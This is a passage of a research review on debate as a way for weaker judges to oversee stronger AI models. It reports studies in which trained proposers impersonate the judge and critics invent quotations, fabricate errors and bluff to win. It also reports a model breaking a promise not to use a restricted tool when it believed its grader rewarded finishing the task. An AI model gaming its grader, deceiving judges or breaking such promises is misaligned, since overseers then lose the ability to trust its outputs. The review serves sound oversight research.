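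In their largest code experiment, about 74 of every 100 solutions by Qwen3.5-122B were right. After consultancy, the judge approved 70 of these and also 16 of the 26 wrong ones. After debate, it still approved 70 of the right ones but only 9 of the wrong ones. F1 rose from about 0.88 to 0.92 for right solutions and from 0.51 to 0.74 for wrong ones. False approvals fell by only 7 percentage points as a share of all solutions, but the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell from about three in five to about one in three.

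The pattern did not hold for every pair of models. The macro-F1 scores below come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June update of the same work. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts that involved some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Own checking, consultancy → debate |
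|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% → 53% |

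Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the first three pairs. There was no detectable difference with the last two, though a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected.

A commenter on the update suspected that debate scored higher partly because macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in balanced proportions, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues checked this by calculating the scores for random verdicts with the same approval rates as in the large Qwen experiment. Random verdicts would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so balance explains about one point of the fourteen-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three pairs that gained.

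The benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment on another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this difference to errors in the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January with both dates included, but its test required nine entries. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, so the test marked all three wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

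### Why three pairs gained and two did not

Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge must treat the critic's argument as a claim to check.

The first condition concerns how the critic's macro-F1 compares with that of a judge who sees only the proposed answer. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairs that gained, 0.7 points higher in the small Qwen pair, and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pair. The more familiar comparison, between how well a model checks solutions and how well it produces them, does not predict the outcome, because every debater was better at checking, including the two whose critiques did not help.

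Elasky and colleagues also tested this condition more directly by keeping the transcripts of the large Qwen debates but replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written them. The new judge scored 0.805 after consultancy, compared with 0.692 for the smaller judge, and 0.837 after debate, almost the same as the smaller judge's 0.833. The advantage of debate shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the better judge had less to learn from the critic. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge did better after consultancy, which halved its gap to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues regard this as the more reliable estimate for this pair.

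Two transcripts illustrate the second condition. In one, the problem asks for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejects a total only if it is smaller than the number of nodes. Without a debate, Qwen3.5-35B reran the sample inputs, found no mistake and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1. The judge then constructed a test that neither debater had run, a tree with three nodes. The smallest total for that tree is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge found that the program would accept a total of 3, which is impossible.

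In the other transcript, the proposer's program prints 4 instead of 1 when the input is zero. The critic named this input, though it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge responded with a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for zero, which it does not have. The judge dismissed the objection and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The checking rates in the table suggest that this second case was typical of the pairs that did not gain. When a critic joined the transcript, the gpt-oss judge's rate of checking for itself fell from 82% to 31%. Claude Opus assigned the labels behind these rates and no person verified a sample, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

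Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the results don't show whether failing just one would be enough to make a debate unsuccessful. Elasky and colleagues also can't fully separate the effect of the critic's lead from that of other differences in capability, especially because two of the three successes came from the puzzles, where the judges were weakest relative to the debaters.

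### What changed with mathematics

The June update adds tests of three of the model pairs on competition mathematics. Debate has now beaten consultancy in five of the eight combinations of model pair and subject. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code, gained on mathematics, while the small Qwen pair gained on neither. Elasky and colleagues now describe the second condition as a capability threshold that varies by subject. Judges below the threshold summarise the critic's arguments or make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they try to check them.

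A threshold explains the small Qwen judge's result better than it explains gpt-oss-20B's result on code. From the answer alone, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.789, higher than any of the three judges in the table that benefited. It seems to have had little to gain from a critic that was no better than itself.

The mathematics results also show that consultancy is a weak baseline. With the gpt-oss pair, macro-F1 was 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when the judge saw only the proposed answer. Debate undid the harm of the one-sided argument but did not improve on the answer alone. With the small Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.625 on the answer alone and 0.575 after the full debate. Debate beat the answer alone only with the large Qwen pair, by about 5 points. On the puzzles, debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points, and on code with the large Qwen pair it did so by 17,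 so those gains hold against both baselines.

In the update, Elasky and colleagues are also more sceptical about what the successful judges are doing. The large Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", although critics probably err on harder questions, which would lower the judge's score in any case. The high checking rates are compatible with this conclusion because they cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct. A judge may check diligently when the critic has found a real flaw and still be unable to recognise a false alarm. The critic and judge also come from the same model family in every pair, so they may share blind spots.

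### Selecting answers that win

More accurate judging of a fixed set of answers helps training only if pursuing the judge's approval leads to better answers. A team at Arcadia Alignment tested this for debate in 2026 without training any models. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

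They then calculated which solution would be selected by drawing *n* at random and keeping the one with the highest score. If a pool holds *N* solutions and a particular one ranks *r*-th from the bottom, the chance of selecting it is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

In a pool of 50, the top-ranked solution has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about a 33% chance when *n* is 20. Raising *n* therefore imitates stronger training to win the judge's approval. Reversing the ranking in the same formula selects critiques that lower the solution's score. The outcome of interest is how often the selected solution is correct.

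On ten programming questions from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. This small-scale judge hacking appeared within 20 samples. When the judge also saw a critique, the same selection made the solutions more accurate, and a rebuttal improved them further. Without a debate, accuracy still fell when the proposer had extra thinking space equal to the debate's length, so the additional text did not explain the improvement.

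Results on the other two subjects were more mixed. On ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of the earlier puzzles, selecting against the judge alone already raised accuracy by about 20 points. On proofs in the formal language Lean, a critique helped and a rebuttal hurt, but extra thinking helped more than the critique. The experiment covered 28 questions in all, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 usually failed them, though 30 randomly selected questions gave similar trends.

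Selecting stronger critiques made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the three subjects. This fits poorly with the theory that the critic's incentive to win keeps the proposer honest. Arcadia Alignment suggests that the selection may have been too weak, or the questions too easy, for the benefit to appear. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, apparently because they included a numerical counterexample that the weaker ones lacked.

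The team's example is less reassuring than it looks, because a wrong calculation led the judge to the right verdict. A program uses an incorrect formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching path. For the smallest branching case, a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The true value is 5, one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other. The weaker critique also calculates 6, concludes that the formula happens to be right in this case, and leaves the judge undecided. The stronger critique calculates 4, concludes that the formula is wrong, and convinces the judge completely. A similar mistake about a correct program might have been just as convincing.

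### Evidence, checking or persuasion

Hidden evidence explains the largest and most consistent gains, but not the results on code and puzzles, where the judges could see everything. There, judges seem to benefit from a second assessment by a model that is better at the task than they are. In the three successful pairs on code and puzzles, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the critic's ability roughly limited how well the judge did. When Elasky and colleagues instead gave the judge more argument from the proposing side on code, using two independent consultants, scores did not improve significantly with the large Qwen pair and fell by almost 6 points with the small one.

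The exchange of arguments contributed much less. In the pairs that gained, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that three rounds were no better than one, and that choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. In a follow-up, Arcadia Alignment attributes most of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging over many of them, and little to picking the most damaging one. Two possible exceptions are the follow-up's programming debates with rebuttals and the hidden-story task, where the more persuasive debater had usually found a better quotation.

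A single critique from a stronger model is therefore the cheaper choice for a developer who only wants more accurate verdicts, provided that the model has first beaten the judge on questions with known answers. But it is a poor test of the incentives that debate creates. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree and earned nothing by winning, so the same commenter called the set-up a "scaffolded grader". A critic rewarded for every rejection has a reason to attack correct solutions too, and a judge that follows its critic this closely would be easy to exploit.

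## What do models learn when they are trained to win debates?

Training a critic to win could teach it to find real mistakes or to persuade a judge to reject correct solutions. Only a few teams have trained language models to win debates, and their results differ.

### More quotations, more accurate judges

The first clear success came from small models that are now out of date. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to argue about stories the judge could not read, the same kind of task Khan and colleagues had used. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

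At each turn, the model wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate to its end from each one and scored the speech by the judge's average confidence in that debater's side. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring speech. The training signal came only from the judge's confidence, not from the correct answer.

The first version of the debater won 31% of its debates against other versions, and the fully trained one won 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when reading the trained debaters' arguments. Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge accepted their side in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

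One possible reason is that trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones, while trained consultants seemed to quote less. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotations from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the models with an untrained GPT-4o as the judge. Win rates under this judge and the original one had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so part of what the consultants had learned worked only on the judge used in their training.

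Rebuttal did little to improve judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, produced equally accurate verdicts. Training the debaters helped judges mostly by giving them better evidence.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so the training could not teach a model to pick the right answer. Their study shows that training models to debate can help a judge, but it does not show that this training makes a model's own answers more truthful.

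### Training a proposer against its critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the second possibility in August 2026 by letting the proposer choose its own answer. They used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed.

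The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution ending in a final answer. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the visible solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is *r*, the fraction of votes that the answer is correct, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

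The training procedure picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. It then compares the rewards to determine which behaviour to reinforce. About half of the training therefore improves solutions and the other half critiques.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model with two other rewards. One was based on the judge's votes on the solution alone, without a critic, and the other was a verifiable reward based on the answer key. The other runs used the key only to measure results. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker judge was then assessing a stronger model.

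### Measuring judge hacking

To avoid giving credit to a judge that simply approves everything, Kenton and colleagues measure how closely the verdicts follow the answer key with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP counts the right answers that the judge approves, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves and FN the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

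Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 63 of these and 12 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.53. The proposer then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge approves 68 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. MCC falls to 0.15, while the proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95, even though the number of right solutions hasn't changed. MCC also falls if the critic misleads the judge. For example, if the judge approved only 20 of the right solutions and 2 of the wrong ones, MCC would be 0.24.

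Without a critic, MCC declined steadily during training. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then fell, as one would expect if a model can become more persuasive without becoming more truthful. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

### Two points at the peak

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one and 77.30% with the verifiable reward, which uses the answer key. The critic therefore added 2.11 points and the verifiable reward added 4.67. Kenton and colleagues describe the critic's gain as recovering 45% of the gap (2.11 / 4.67).

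That percentage is less precise than it looks, because the verifiable-reward figure comes from a single run. If that figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same calculation would give about 66%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that the estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

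Stability matters more than the two extra points. A developer needs an answer key to find the peak, and a developer with a key could train on it directly. Without a key, the developer sees only the reward, which in the baseline keeps rising while the model gets worse, so they can't tell when to stop. In the debate runs, training for too long did little harm.

Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. To check, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first quarter. After that neither improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles.

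### What each side learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to impersonate other participants by inserting comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. In response, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, even though nobody was training the judge.

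Tricks like these probably spread because they work on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the verifiable reward rose quickly on those problems but ended up lower on new ones. Gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems much better. The ability to convince a judge apparently generalises more easily than mathematical ability, so even a few problems that allow reward hacking could affect a model's behaviour widely.

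With a critic, the proposer stopped impersonating people, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The judge went through the solution and the critique step by step. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of a problem, such as whether its numbers were real or complex. These quibbles occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority.

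The "Honest Broker" prompt, which includes the instruction that the critic's "primary duty is to the truth", made no lasting difference. After training, critics with this prompt attacked and quibbled in the same way as critics told to argue against the solution, because both received the same reward, 1 − *r*.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on keeping the critiques short. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, the judge was biased towards long text, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that accuracy then collapsed. This is probably because the proposer lost nearly every time, so it earned almost the same reward for right and wrong solutions.

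They solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over the limit. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the debate.

A word limit also restricts honest critics, since 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error. More importantly, the zero-sum game did not produce good results until its designers found a restriction that balanced it. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to lead to judge hacking by default if nobody restricts the players. A developer without an answer key could at least notice that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but that might also mean the problems were too hard for the proposer.

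Other changes to the training did not help. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline sharper. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer were no better than no critic. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, by contrast, an unoptimised critic provided nearly all of the benefit. Selection only chooses among responses a model already gives, so those experiments may not reveal tricks that a proposer develops over many rounds of training and that a fixed critic would never learn to counter.

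### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer quickly hacked this judge with comments such as "The judge is convinced".

A critic slowed the hacking but learned to bluff, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem and emphasised its claims in bold and capitals. Its valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes.

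With the handicapped judge, letting the proposer reply to the critique improved both MCC and accuracy. The proposer became almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate, which suggests that the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level. The proposer also used capitals and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no benefit, probably because one critique already kept its verdicts reliable.

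### Prompts that ask for the wrong answer

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, and sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as with the normal prompt. This happened with and without a critic, but the judge remained more reliable with a critic.

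With the handicapped judge, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict each time. The proposer still reached roughly its usual peak. But the critic fabricated arithmetic errors throughout, and training did not correct this because a fabricated error that convinces the judge earns the same reward as a real one.

The proposer probably stopped following its instruction because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that a prompt induces a mild form of misalignment. They did not test a model that had learned in earlier training to give wrong answers and hide that it was doing so.

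### Paying the critic for the truth

An obvious remedy for bluffing is to reward the critic for correct verdicts. Kenton and colleagues tried two versions of this, using the answer key and a fixed set of solutions. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

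The critic could therefore recognise many mistakes but had trouble using them to persuade the judge. The judge may vote too erratically to provide a clear training signal, or may stick too closely to its initial judgement. Kenton and colleagues did not investigate which explanation is right. They suggest that steering a judge towards the truth in both directions is harder than always attacking, which lets a critic exploit the judge's blind spots.

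This correction incentive removes the reward for false attacks, but it requires an answer key during training. The reward also still depends on the judge, so the judge's limits remain.

### Better proposals from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who found that the critic hacked the judge. In that experiment, Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the longest version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, the proposer replied, and the critic gave the final response.

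The proposals improved throughout training. With the Llama judge, they ended up more accurate than proposals from training without a critic, but less accurate than proposals from training on the answer key. Wells and colleagues present this as an illustration because it comes from one random seed and they had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

After the first 50 training steps, however, the judge became much less accurate in the four-turn debates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive terms, for instance by declaring that it fell short of a complete proof. Some critics first agreed that the solution looked correct, then condemned it in their final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

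Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic always gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no incentive to concede that a solution is correct. It also speaks last, so the proposer can't answer its final claims. They suggest heavily penalising a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They are unsure whether such fixes would make the game robust or only lead critics to use subtler tricks.

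Proposals can improve even under a judge that is mostly wrong, as long as it approves right solutions more often than wrong ones. If the judge approves a right solution with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, a right solution earns *a* − *b* more on average, and this difference pushes the proposer towards right answers.

Suppose 90% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right solutions (*a* = 0.9) and 50% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.5). The judge is correct 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. If relentless attacks then reduce *a* to 0.4 and *b* to 0, the judge is correct only 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 46% of the time. But *a* − *b* is still 0.4, so the proposer has as much incentive as before to be right. That incentive disappears only when the critic wins so consistently that *a* falls to the level of *b*, which would account for the collapse in the DeepMind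 runs without a word limit.

### Why the two results differ

The critic had the same incentive in both experiments, so the incentive can't explain the difference. Speaking last can't explain it alone either, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind runs and the judge remained reliable. Speaking last probably matters more with a weak judge, since the handicapped judge did better when the proposer could reply.

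Kenton and colleagues say a key difference between the experiments is that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems before training. Easy problems may encourage judge hacking because they give an honest critic few chances to win. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most 5% of debates, and must mislead the judge to win any more. If 70% are correct, it can win up to 30% honestly. In both cases, the critic has more to gain by attacking correct solutions. The same problem may arise when debate training succeeds, because the proposer makes fewer mistakes as it improves and an honest critic's reward shrinks.

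Critique length is at least as plausible an explanation. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the longest DeepMind limit, and Kenton and colleagues saw their critic dominate when they set no limit. The judge's strength also matters. The handicapped DeepMind judge accepted bluffs much as the Llama judge did. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the decline was slower and less severe. That judge could assess the solutions almost perfectly at the start, so the critic had little to add, and debate no longer produced clearly better proposals than the baseline.

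Some of the disagreement may also come from the measurements. Wells and colleagues tracked the judge's accuracy, whereas Kenton and colleagues tracked MCC. In the example above, accuracy falls from 86% to 46%, but MCC falls only from 0.35 to 0.25. Since MCC still falls, the choice of measure can't explain all of the difference. Both teams tried more than one judge, and Kenton and colleagues tried several word limits, but neither team repeated its experiment with the other's problems, length limit or judge, so we don't know how much each of these contributed.

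### Better answers, reliable verdicts and honest arguments

The experiments are easier to reconcile if we ask separately whether training improved the model's answers, whether it kept the judge's verdicts reliable, and whether it taught the debaters to argue honestly.

| Training | Model's answers | Judge's verdicts | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues, assigned sides | Not tested | 4 points more accurate | More quotations, little effective rebuttal |
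| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Improve, then get worse | Increasingly approve wrong answers | Proposer impersonates the judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, critic with a word limit | Improve and stay better | Stay reliable for much longer | Critic raises both real gaps and quibbles |
| Kenton and colleagues, handicapped judge and critic | Better than without a critic | Become less reliable | Critic invents quotations |
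| Wells and colleagues, Llama judge, four turns | Improve | Increasingly reject right answers | Critic makes harsh, unfounded attacks |

Kenton and colleagues care mainly about the answers. After training, they would keep only the proposer's opening solution. In their post, they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible regardless of guilt, and they accept that the critic may lie. On this view, an overly harsh critic can be useful because the proposer has to write solutions that withstand unfair attacks.

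They are less comfortable with how their critic argued, because it wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. These tactics may distract a judge from a real but subtle mistake, and the proposer would then learn that such mistakes go unpunished. Using the debate itself, for example to check an important answer after training, would also require a trustworthy verdict, which the Llama judge could no longer provide.

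The proposer and the critic share one set of weights, so the model keeps what it learned as a critic even when the critic's text is discarded. Kenton and colleagues warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, but they did not test whether a model that has practised bluffing as a critic becomes less honest in ordinary use. They also scored only final answers, so a proposer could reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still count as a success.

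### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn something more general than a particular trick, which is to work out what its grader rewards and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from judge hacking, where a model can repeat a trick that happens to work without representing the grader at all. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

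To test whether a model sides with graders over its developers, researchers train two copies of it on invented documents, such as articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward some behaviour and that the company's leadership wants the opposite. The other learns the reverse. The researchers then compare how often the two copies show the behaviour. If the copy taught that graders reward the behaviour shows it much more often, the model is siding with the grader.

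*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish without it. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training.

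The same trend appeared in trivial choices of coding style, where the late versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early ones did. When neither party was the grader, their tendency to side with users or leadership changed comparatively little. The increase therefore seems specific to graders rather than part of a general rise in obedience.

The o3 run was not debate training, and Højmark and colleagues did not test debaters. But a debate judge is also a grader, and a proposer that answers correctly because the judge approves of correct answers looks the same as one that aims to be correct. Either could produce a stable MCC. The difference might appear only when the proposer works without the judge, which is when people would start using its answers.

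## Can judges be swayed by rhetoric and prior belief?

When a judge's verdict sets the reward, training reinforces whatever influences the verdict. The verdict should depend on evidence, but it may also depend on the length of a speech, technical vocabulary, speaking order or what the judge believed beforehand. Either debater can benefit from a long speech, but a prior belief helps only the debater whose answer the judge already favours. If the judge is mistaken, that debater is defending a falsehood. Several recent experiments measure these influences using debaters that the researchers prompted but did not train.

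### Judges who start out wrong

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges first decided whether specific claims about the disease were true, then questioned two copies of GPT-4o (now long out of date) that argued opposite sides and cited sources. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, where a single copy argued a randomly assigned side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

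Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics' was 4.7 points higher, a difference that is not statistically significant. The paper's abstract describes these gaps as improvements from debate, but debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The mainstream gap is wider because consultancy made those judges 7.5 points less accurate.

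Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to abandon correct answers. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge who was right, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

The experiment is a weak test of prior belief because the sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges (62.0% against 64.2%). Their general outlook hardly affected their answers on these claims.

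Carro, Mester and colleagues designed a sharper test for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each. One false statement is that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They also wrote ten pairs of specific statements for each subject, with one statement in each pair matching the true general statement and the other matching the false one. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who believes the false general statement will tend to choose the second.

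Participants stated their general belief, chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The experiments collected 507 human judgments in all, but only 92 test the basic debate.

| What people read | General belief | People | Right before | Right after | Mean confidence |
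|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 → 66 |
| Debate | Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 → 70 |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 → 73 |
| Consultancy | Mistaken | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 → 74 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | Correct | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% | 58 → 64 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | Mistaken | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% | 49 → 51 |

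Across both belief groups, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people switched from a wrong answer to the correct one, and four did the reverse. After consultancy, in which a single advocate argues unopposed, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%), but confidence rose more than it did after debate.

The judges' final accuracy is less impressive than their gain. They chose between two statements, so guessing would score 50%, and they started below that. Guessing would also get at least 53 of 92 questions right about 9% of the time. The consultancy group happened to start ten points higher, so the two groups finished only nine points apart.

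The evidence from Carro and colleagues doesn't establish their further suggestion that the benefit carries over to related questions. People who read a debate on one point and then answered a question about another were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing (*p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons). The argument for transfer is that this score is close to the 57.6% in the ordinary debate condition. But the uncertainty on the difference runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with a large loss of benefit.

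The most worrying figure in the table for training is the 44.4% for judges who started with a mistaken belief. They moved a long way towards the truth but still sided with the falsehood more often than not, so a debater who faced only these judges would do better to lie. Judges with correct beliefs outweighed them in this experiment because the researchers balanced the two groups and the debaters did not know what each judge believed, but there would be no such balance on a question where most people share a misconception.

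Confidence could help to filter verdicts. In the pooled data from debates and group discussions, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, but this would discard most verdicts and give debaters a reason to make judges feel certain.

### What happens when the judge is a model

Most proposals for training by debate use a model as the judge, because people are too slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. Without being told what to believe, these models could already answer many of the questions correctly.

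| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, a significant drop. The small Gemma model's accuracy fell from fairly good to chance level. Carro and colleagues suggest that debates gave these judges few new facts, unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments. These judges also had to read three turns of capable argument for the wrong answer.

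To imitate prejudiced judges, the researchers wrote a correct or mistaken general belief into the models' instructions. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it had received. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a mistaken one. Neither change is significant alone, but a variant with a question about a related point produced larger shifts in the same directions. Consultancy had the opposite effect, moving accuracy in both groups towards the middle, as one would expect from a judge that defers to the only advocate it hears. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction, and its accuracy with a mistaken belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

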